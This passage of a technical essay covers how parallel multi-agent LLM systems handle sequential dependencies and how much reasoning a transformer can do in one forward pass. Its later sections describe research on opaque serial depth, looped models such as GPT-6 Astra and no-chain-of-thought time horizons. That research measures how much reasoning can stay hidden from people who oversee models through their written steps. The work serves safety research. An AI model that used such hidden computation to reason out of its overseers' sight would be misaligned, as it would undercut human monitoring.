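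Kim and colleagues conclude that teams do badly on sequential tasks, but their evidence for this is mixed. They fixed the total number of turns, so each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone. That is a serious handicap when one agent has to do most of the steps. They compared success, not how much time the teams saved. Their score for sequential dependence and difficulty was also nearly the same for financial analysis (0.41) as for crafting (0.42), so their explanation relies mostly on the records of what the agents did. Those records show that unnecessary delegation can be harmful, even when the chain is only three steps long.

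Besides struggling with dependencies, teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues use this to explain the losses in software repair. A formula they fitted to the results correctly predicted the best setup in 87% of new cases, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success.

### Running several whole plans at once

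Even when the steps of a plan must be done in order, a system can try several plans at the same time. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with M1-Parallel, which runs several copies of Magentic-One and stops when the first copy gives an answer. Magentic-One is a team of agents with a coordinator that revises its plan as results arrive.

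One task required the coordinates of US presidents' birthplaces. One plan was to scroll through a Wikipedia page for the places and rely on the model's memory for their coordinates. Another was to search the web for the coordinates. The fastest was to find a page that listed the birthplaces, then write a short program to look up their coordinates.

The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, a test that involves web searches, files and code, and ran all the agents on GPT-4o. They compared M1-Parallel with a single copy of Magentic-One:

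| Copies | Speedup | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.8 times as much |
| 5 | 1.8 to 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times as much |

The ranges cover the test's three difficulty levels. M1-Parallel solved about as many tasks as the single copy. Asking the coordinator for deliberately different plans worked no better than asking it for a plan several times.

The gain from this method depends on how much the chains vary in length, because it doesn't shorten any of them. If a plan is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 30 minutes, one plan takes 20 minutes on average, the fastest of three takes 15, and the fastest of five takes a little over 13. Running more copies can't bring the time below 10 minutes.

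The first copy to finish may have stopped too early. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Xu, Tian and Jiang, 2026) ran three plans at once on GAIA with a different model, Qwen-Plus, and also ran independent steps within each plan in parallel. On the easiest questions, taking the first valid answer reduced accuracy from 43% to between 36% and 39%. Waiting for two answers and having a model choose between them raised accuracy to 57% when the plans followed deliberately different strategies, but this took almost as long as the original system.

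On the hardest questions, the same method cut the average time from 772 seconds to 268. But accuracy was only 10%, so it saved time mostly on questions it got wrong. Xu and colleagues also found that splitting each plan into smaller pieces didn't reliably help.

### Writing a program with several agents

Some dependencies are easier to see in software, because each file lists the files it imports. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents Co-Coder, a system that uses these imports to divide a program between agents. A model first writes a blueprint of the files, their functions and their imports. Co-Coder then gives each group of closely connected files to one agent, which can start on a file once its dependencies are ready.

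The choice of groups is a compromise between two costs. If one agent writes many files, the others have less to do and the longest path grows. If many agents write a few files each, they have to pass more information to one another. Co-Coder looks for groups with a low value of

*W* + α*C*,

where *W* is the time along the longest path, *C* is the amount of information that crosses between groups, and α sets how much that information costs.

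On 18 Python projects with about 12 files each, Co-Coder took less than half as long as a single agent, a speedup of 2.10 times. All the methods used GPT-5 mini, and the times don't include running the final tests:

| Method | Average time | Tests passed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2,756 seconds | 20.1% | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 1,771 seconds | 23.3% | $1.65 |
| Claude Code with a team of agents | 680 seconds | 16.3% | $0.38 |
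| Co-Coder | 1,315 seconds | 34.1% | $0.67 |

Parallel work explains only part of the speedup. If cost is a rough guide to the amount of work, Co-Coder did 65% of the single agent's work in 48% of the time, so it kept only about 1.4 agents busy on average. Using one agent per file kept about 2.5 agents busy, but much of their work was unproductive. Co-Coder's advantage therefore seems to come as much from avoiding repeated work as from working in parallel.

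The improvement in tests passed was larger for projects with more imports per file. But Co-Coder was slower than a single agent on a library with only three files, taking 752 seconds instead of 639. It also can't save time if almost every file depends on every other, because it then puts them all in one group. None of the methods passed any tests on the largest project, the web framework Flask, so these speedups don't show that agents can build large programs quickly.

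### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

A planner lists the dependencies she can see before work begins, but usually leaves out choices that several tasks share. A programmer who writes two files one after the other might store prices in pence in the first and do the same in the second without thinking about it. If two programmers write the files at the same time, one may use pence and the other pounds. Each file then works on its own, but the program charges customers the wrong amount. The second file depended on a choice made in the first, although neither imports the other.

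The problem often appears only when someone combines the parts. Files don't fit together, or they pass their own tests but fail when combined, and someone has to rewrite them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents that each wrote one file often produced conflicting interfaces and had to regenerate code. On ten smaller projects, this approach cost 44% more than a single agent and took just as long.

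Workers also repeat effort before they have produced anything, because each of them has to read the same background. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, call this the re-exploration cost, and the cost of reconciling inconsistent results the alignment cost. Their system sorts a project's tasks into layers, so that each layer needs results only from earlier ones. It then compares two estimates for each layer:

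- in turn: the sum of all the tasks
- in parallel: the longest task + re-exploration + alignment

To reduce re-exploration, each agent starts with a copy of the coordinator's conversation. To reduce alignment work, the coordinator writes down names, formats and other shared choices before the agents begin. SquidAgent then assumes re-exploration adds no cost, and runs a layer in parallel only if running it sequentially would cost more than 1.9 times as much.

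For example, suppose a layer has six chapters of 3,000 tokens each, and agreeing on the notation takes 2,000 tokens. Writing the chapters one after another takes 18,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 in parallel, so the ratio is 3.6 and SquidAgent uses six agents. If four appendices of 2,000 tokens each refer to one another and need 2,500 tokens of shared decisions, the ratio is 8,000/4,500, or about 1.8, and one agent writes them all.

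Lin and colleagues compared SquidAgent with Claude Code working without extra instructions on nine tasks, including a survival game, an online shop and a mathematics reference book. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. SquidAgent finished 2.6 times as fast on average, and a second model judged the quality to be about the same (98% of requirements met, against 97%).

On four of the tasks, the researchers also switched off one part of SquidAgent at a time:

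| Version | Words per second |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 42.9 |
| Without shared choices written in advance | 32.6 |
| Without copies of the coordinator's conversation | 30.9 |
| Runs every possible layer in parallel | 29.1 |

Running everything in parallel hurt performance most. In the mathematics book, four appendices looked independent but contained many references to one another. The system produced 34 to 41 words per second when separate agents wrote them, and 45 to 51 when one agent wrote them in turn. Lin and colleagues set the threshold at 1.9 because the result of this test changed there, so the book is a weak test of the rule. They also designed all nine tasks themselves.

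A dependency list can also include unnecessary dependencies. A programmer who needs a function from another file may be able to start before anyone has written it, as long as she knows its name, inputs and what it returns. Agreeing on these first has the same effect as fixing the statements of lemmas before proving them.

### Estimating the chain of a small project

A firm that repairs boilers wants a web page where customers can book a visit. Its planner begins with a list of tasks, how long each will take, and what each has to wait for. She then works out when each task can finish if there are enough workers:

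| Task | Hours | Waits for | Finishes at hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 3 | Nothing | 3 |
| Booking rules on the server | 6 | Database | 9 |
| Web page with a calendar | 8 | Nothing | 8 |
| Email reminders | 3 | Database | 6 |
| Connect the page to the server | 2 | Booking rules, web page | 11 |
| Test everything and fix faults | 4 | Connection, reminders | 15 |

The tasks add up to 26 hours of work. The longest path takes 15 hours and runs through the database, the booking rules, the connection and the tests.

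A planner shouldn't rely on language models' own estimates of how long they will take to do the work. Lin and colleagues found that across 59 tasks, a model's predicted times had a correlation of only 0.16 with the actual times, while its predictions of how many tokens it would write had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual counts. Token predictions don't include time spent waiting for tools, so the planner has to add that separately.

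She then checks whether tasks that could run at the same time require both workers to make the same choice. Whoever builds the database and whoever builds the web page must both decide what a booking contains. One might let customers choose an exact hour, while the other allows only a morning or an afternoon. The planner adds a one-hour task at the start to settle this, and both the database and the page wait for it. The project now takes 16 hours.

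Without that extra hour, the mismatch might go unnoticed until the page and the server are connected at hour 11. If rebuilding the calendar then takes five hours and reconnecting it takes two, the tests start at hour 18 and the project ends at hour 22.

Next, she checks whether each task has to wait for everything on its list. Somebody can write the tests as soon as it is clear what a booking contains, even though nobody can run them until the program is complete. Moving an hour of test writing earlier brings the total back down to 15 hours.

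Testing and fixing also form a loop. The remaining three hours allow three one-hour rounds. If every repair exposes another fault and the programmers need eight rounds, the project takes 20 hours. The planner should give a range, because a single figure would hide how much the total depends on the number of rounds.

Finally, she compares the longest path with the number of workers. The project now contains 27 hours of work, including the hour spent agreeing on what a booking is. One worker needs 27 hours, two need 16, and three need 15, which a fourth wouldn't reduce.

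These times don't include handing work over. The web page is ready an hour before the booking rules, so its programmer can spend half an hour reading the agreed description and another half an hour explaining the page to whoever connects it without delaying the project. Any more time spent on these handovers would delay it. Giving all the tasks on the longest path to the same worker avoids handovers where they would cause the most delay.

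After the project, the planner can compare her list with a record of the work people had to redo. For example, if someone rewrote the email reminders because the booking rules had changed, the list was missing an arrow from the booking rules to the reminders.

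## How much of a chain fits into one forward pass

A model that has to give a tree's answer straight away must fit every step the answer requires into its fixed stack of layers. It can't make room for a longer chain, as the boiler firm's planner could by moving her deadline.

### Wide layers in a fixed order

A transformer reading a 1,000-token prompt keeps a list of numbers for each token, which may be several thousand numbers long. Every layer updates all 1,000 lists at the same time. First, each list takes in a weighted average of information from its own and earlier positions, a step called attention. Then a small network transforms each list separately.

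Each layer needs the output of the one below it, so a path from the prompt to the next token passes through each layer at most once. A longer prompt gives every layer more vectors to process but doesn't add layers. Results from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only through a token the model writes.

To study what such a network can't do, theorists compare it with circuits of majority gates. A majority gate outputs true if more than half of its inputs are true, so it can take a count over the whole prompt in one step, much as attention takes an average. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved in 2022 that circuits with a fixed number of levels can simulate an idealised transformer, however long the prompt is. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these fixed-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC, where the number of levels can grow as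 a power of log *n*.

The exact result depends on the assumptions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that some versions allow about log *n* levels. For example, if each gate can take only two inputs, a single average over *n* tokens needs log₂ *n* levels.

Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P, although nobody has proved that the two differ. If they are right, no single transformer can answer P-complete questions of every length in one pass. Some questions with short chains are also hard to fit into one pass. For example, given five cups in a row and a list of *n* swaps, we can find the final order in about log₂ *n* rounds by combining neighbouring swaps into tables, as with finite-state machines. But no known method uses a fixed number of rounds for every *n* and a practical number of workers.

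Tracking the cups takes only a little more depth. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) considers transformers that repeat a block of middle layers a number of times that grows with log *n*. These transformers can simulate any finite-state machine, including the one for the cups, and can work out whether two points in a network are connected.

### What the theorems leave open

Results about every possible length don't tell us where a particular network will fail, because they don't specify how many layers it takes to combine neighbouring tables. If it takes three, a network with 60 layers can do this 20 times, which is enough for about a million swaps. If it takes six, the network can do it ten times and handle 1,024 swaps. Since real models have a maximum prompt length, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* treats the depth needed for all inputs up to that length as the more practical question.

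*Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* relates a transformer's layers to the rounds in a standard model of a computing cluster, where many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. A transformer can carry out any *R*-round procedure with depth proportional to *R*, and a cluster can simulate an *L*-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to *L*. If a well-known conjecture about these clusters is true, transformers can't solve certain network problems with much less than logarithmic depth.

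A decomposition tree whose calls exchange short messages looks much like such a procedure. But the cluster model counts only rounds of communication, so it treats a machine that computes for 15 minutes between messages the same as one that adds two numbers. In a real network, the computation between messages also uses up layers.

### A budget of layers

Suppose a call takes ℓ layers once its inputs are ready. A network with *L* layers can then carry out about *L*/ℓ calls in sequence. For the earlier trees with five levels of delegation and ten questions per asker, this leaves the following number of layers for each call:

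| Rounds per asker | Longest chain | Layers per call, 60-layer network | Layers per call, 120-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 63 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 111,111 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

Only the first tree leaves enough layers for each call to do much computation. A network that followed the second tree step by step would have to complete each call in one or two layers, with none left for processing the question.

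The 100,000 calls at the bottom of the first tree are limited by the model's width instead. In a prompt of 131,072 tokens, each call could use a separate token's list of numbers. If the prompt has only 100 tokens, 1,000 calls have to share each list. With 8,192 numbers per list, each call gets about eight, which may be enough for a yes or no but not for a page of notes.

The steps in the earlier examples divide like this:

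| Step | Example | What it mostly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Answering independent sub-questions | Rate 100 paragraphs for relevance | Width |
| Enumerating possibilities | Work out what a step would return for each of eight inputs | Width |
| Checking stated claims | Check the 27 rows, columns and boxes of a finished Sudoku | Width |
| Updating a state | Find the order of the cups after the next swap | Layers |
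| Asking a question chosen after an answer | Look up the error code that the boiler is showing | Layers |

Calls that run in parallel still take some layers, but the number hardly depends on how many calls there are. Enumeration can also save layers. If each call takes ℓ = 5 layers, a chain of 64 calls run in sequence needs 320 layers. The table method cuts the chain to seven calls, or 35 layers, which would fit into a 60-layer network. As before, this requires short messages.

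*L*/ℓ is an optimistic estimate. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) points out that many layers typically contribute very little to a transformer's prediction. Layers are also not interchangeable, because each has its own weights. If a network stores a fact in layer 40 but needs it for the first of two lookups, only the layers above 40 are left for the second. An ordinary transformer may therefore have to learn the same fact in several places to use it at different points in a chain.

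### Depth in elementary operations

Layer counts are a poor way to compare models with different designs, because one kind of layer may do more steps in sequence than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore defined opaque serial depth using circuits, in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. Opaque serial depth is the longest path between one readable point, such as a token, and the next in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model. The number of gates is limited to a polynomial in the number of parameters, because otherwise a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

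The paper's smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply a function. The second takes four, one to multiply, two to add four numbers, and one to apply a function. The output takes three, so the total depth is nine.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is impractical, so the researchers calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models:

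| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Most of the difference in depth comes from the number of layers, each of which adds 170 to 190 operations.

Sheffield and colleagues, writing for Redwood Research, changed two parts of the definition. First, they specify more precisely what counts as a readable point. The model must have learned to produce that kind of output by imitating material people can understand, and developers must not have later added symbols without human meanings or trained the model to use the old ones for a different kind of data. Second, they let each gate apply any function to a pair of 32-bit values, and they limit the circuit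 to 10^26 gates. One such gate can replace several simpler ones, so the upper bound on depth for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Depths calculated under the two definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

For a standard transformer, Redwood's measure is roughly

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of each token's list, *S* is the number of tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. With 60 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the depth is

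60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

Doubling the number of layers doubles this to 10,320. Doubling the length of the lists raises it only to 5,400, and doubling the number of tokens raises it to 5,220.

These units are elementary operations, not calls. Each layer in the example has a depth of 86 operations, and adding up a list of 8,192 numbers takes 13. A depth of 5,160 is therefore 60 layers, which is enough for 12 calls in sequence if each call needs five layers.

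A high depth figure may not mean that a model can reason for longer. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with published weights, every layer runs two routines that repeatedly rescale a table of 16 numbers. Each routine adds 100 to the depth, so over 61 layers they add 12,200. But the routines use no learned weights and handle too few numbers to carry out a useful chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure.

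None of the open models examined that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, so a model with 16 times as many parameters is about twice as deep. If spending on training computation continues its historical trend, depth is estimated to double only every three to four years.

Vegesna and Dahal similarly find that leading models have about 100 layers, roughly as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. Depth may not stay at this level, because it partly reflects what developers have chosen to scale. In their experiments, language models of fixed width kept improving with depth up to 128 layers, and they propose working towards networks with ten million layers.

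### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, adds depth without adding parameters by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block before the model writes anything. If a 60-layer model runs its middle 20 layers three times, *L* in the budget should be 100. A fact stored in that block is also available at three points in the chain.

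*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI has used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. The Information, a technology publication, first reported the news. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that such loops add hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do. The important question is therefore how much depth they add.

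Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* treats this as reassuring about the worst fears, but still as a step towards more hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

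Tripling *L* triples the number of calls that fit in sequence. That would still be too few to follow step by step the tree with two rounds per asker, unless each call took fewer than three layers.

Pachocki didn't specify in his statement whether he was counting the depth behind one token or behind a whole answer. In an ordinary transformer, the depth behind one token is what matters, because information gets from the top of the stack back to the bottom only through written tokens. But in one published design for looped models, early passes over a new token can read what late passes stored for previous tokens. Hidden chains can then continue from token to token, so their maximum length grows with the length of the text. There is no public evidence that Astra does this, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to rule it out.

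Other designs remove the limit. A model that feeds its hidden state back to its first layer 1,000 times, without turning it into words, has 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single pass.

### What models can answer without writing

A network's depth limits how long a chain it could follow, but the network may not have learned to use all of that depth. To find out how much it uses, researchers ask models for an immediate answer. The *Think Fast* study (Gould, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) tested models this way on a large collection of tasks, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated most of them in September with OpenAI's new model.

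In one task, N-hop lookup, the model has to follow N links in a row, each pointing to the place to look next. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, got 63% of the problems right. Astra got all of them right, including those with ten links.

If Astra has about 100 layers of computation and follows the ten links one at a time, each lookup takes at most ten layers. But if all the links are in the prompt, it could instead work out where every pair of links leads, then every four, then every eight. Ten links would take four rounds of this, so each round could use up to 25 layers. We therefore can't determine ℓ from this result. Chains of 50 or 100 links would help separate the two explanations, because following the links one at a time would take five or ten times as many layers, while combining them in pairs would take only two or three more rounds.

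The studies also estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. Researchers calculate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates on short and long tasks. For GPT-5.5 without written reasoning, the horizon was three minutes, with an uncertainty range from 50 seconds to about an hour. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* had predicted that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

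Astra may have reached the second figure already, but the tasks were too easy for the researchers to be sure. It scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so there was little to show where the curve should fall. Their estimate depends on how they dealt with this:

| Method, using tasks with short answers | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Real tasks only | 2.5 hours |
| Real tasks plus ten invented sets of longer ones, all scored as zero | 19 minutes |
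| Real tasks without the sets that Astra had mastered | 9 minutes |

The invented tasks would take people between 2 and 96 hours. With these included, the uncertainty range is eight minutes to an hour, and the researchers guess 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics.

One reader objected to the zeros. Given the real results, the reader wouldn't have been surprised if Astra had succeeded on 60% of tasks that take people two to four hours, and thought it safer to conclude only that Astra's horizon, if it has a meaningful one, is probably above eight minutes. The researchers replied that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, solving 31% of the Sudokus and 15% of the KenKens, a similar number puzzle, so longer versions could well have given scores near zero. But when they added three invented sets instead of ten, at 32, 64 and 128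 hours, the estimate rose to an hour and the range stretched to almost six hours.

The upper limit is less firm than the lower limit because it comes from results that the researchers made up. When only the real tasks are used, the lower limit is 13 minutes, compared with a central estimate of three minutes for GPT-5.5.

A single horizon also hides large differences between tasks. Separate curves for the 16 sets that allowed a fit gave horizons from 15 seconds, for KenKen, to 2.6 hours. The human times can also be uncertain. For example, in earlier work on mathematics problems at Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model estimate how long contestants would take.

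A network with a horizon of 30 minutes may use a much shorter chain of thoughts than a person would in that time. People spend much of the 30 minutes recalling facts, doing sums and trying alternatives one after another, while a network can do many of these things in parallel.

### Extra tokens that say nothing

Filler tokens give a network more width without more time to write. The researchers added numbers, counting up from 1, to the end of the prompt, then asked for an immediate answer as before. The numbers carry no information about the problem, but each has its own list that the network can use as working space.

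By Redwood's formula, adding 1,000 tokens to a 128-token prompt makes a 60-layer network with lists of 8,192 numbers about 5% deeper, while the number of lists becomes almost nine times as large. In an ordinary transformer, any substantial improvement should therefore come from the added width.

On competition mathematics, Astra's accuracy rose with the number of filler tokens:

| Filler tokens | Accuracy |
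|---|---|
| 0 | 77% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 89% |

So for some of these problems, Astra already had enough layers but not enough working space. The gain levelled off after 500 tokens, which suggests that something other than space kept Astra from solving the rest. That could be depth or missing knowledge.

Filler tokens helped less or not at all on other tasks. On a hashing task, which the researchers classify as needing serial reasoning, 1,000 filler tokens raised accuracy from 20% to 25%. On a strategy task with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Astra already answered every N-hop question correctly, so filler couldn't improve its score.

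This reading depends on Astra's design. If its early passes can read what late passes stored for previous tokens, filler tokens would give it more depth as well as more width. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 answers, which rules out hidden reasoning, the simplest alternative explanation, but not added depth. An experiment on an open model with an ordinary stack of layers would be better evidence about width.

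### Whether a distilled model needs the tree's own chain

A model trained on a tree's answers can use any method that gets from the question to the answer, so it needs only enough layers for the shallowest method with a feasible width. Copying the tree's chain of *S* calls, at ℓ layers each, takes at most *S* × ℓ layers, but another method may take far fewer.

Christiano and colleagues expected training to find such shortcuts, and their nine-layer network probably did. The evidence is clearer for multiplication, because researchers looked inside the network. People do long multiplication digit by digit, writing down partial products and carrying as they go. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago, a two-layer model learned to multiply with 99% accuracy without writing down any of these steps. Its attention patterns formed a sparse binary tree, in which it stored partial products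 and retrieved them when needed.

The same two-layer model had failed completely under standard training, but it succeeded when the researchers also trained it to predict the running sum at each step. Two layers were therefore enough for the task, so a distilled model's failure doesn't prove that it has too few layers.

A decomposition tree produces many intermediate answers that could guide a model in the same way. Iterated amplification trains the model to give these answers to separate questions, but doesn't require it to work them out while answering a larger question. Developers could add that requirement. As Sheffield and colleagues note, training a model to do written steps within one forward pass doesn't make the pass any deeper, so such training can help only if the steps, or a shortcut that replaces them, fit into the model's existing layers.

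The other view, which follows from the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, is that some tasks have no shortcut for training to find. Time-lock puzzles are the clearest example. If a 60-layer model could give the result of a million squarings for any new 600-digit number in one forward pass, without knowing the number's prime factors, it would break the assumption that keeps these puzzles secure. The model could memorise solutions to puzzles from its training, but they wouldn't help with a new one.

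Both views can be right because they apply to different tasks. The tasks differ partly in whether the intermediate answers are the same each time. In the boiler example, an error code means the same thing for every boiler of that model, so a network can learn it. The network can also learn directly which part is needed for each code, which replaces two lookups with one. With 1,000 boiler models and 100 codes each, there are 100,000 such facts to store. But a chain of ten choices with 100 options each has 10^20 possible versions, far too many to learn in advance. The network also can't learn from training which code the display is showing today or whether the shop has a fan in stock.

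When the intermediate answers do change with each question, how much of the chain fits into one pass depends on how compactly the network can represent the combined effect of several steps, as with the teams of workers. The network can combine swaps of five cups pairwise because any series of swaps has one of only 120 possible effects. If a researcher's next question depends on details anywhere in ten pages of notes, the network probably has to follow her steps in order.

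The required accuracy also matters. Suppose a puzzle starts with a small number and applies 50 operations, many of which divide by a whole number and drop the remainder. The result will often be 0 or 1, so a model can do well by guessing. But if the puzzle applies 50 random swaps to five cups, a guess is right less than 2% of the time, because an even number of swaps can produce 60 of the 120 possible orders and each of those 60 is about equally likely. A distilled model may therefore match a tree on most questions but be unable to replace it on the ones that need the whole chain. For a similar reason, Sheffield and colleagues don't accept equal test scores as proof that a shallower model computes the same function as a deeper one.

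Developers can test whether a model has enough depth for a task by comparing its performance on questions whose trees have the same number of calls but chains of different lengths. If the model fails on the long chains, they can add filler tokens or width, then separately add layers or let it write its steps. If only the added layers or written steps help, the model is short of depth. They should also try training it on the intermediate answers, since the two-layer model would have failed this test too before it was trained on the running sums.
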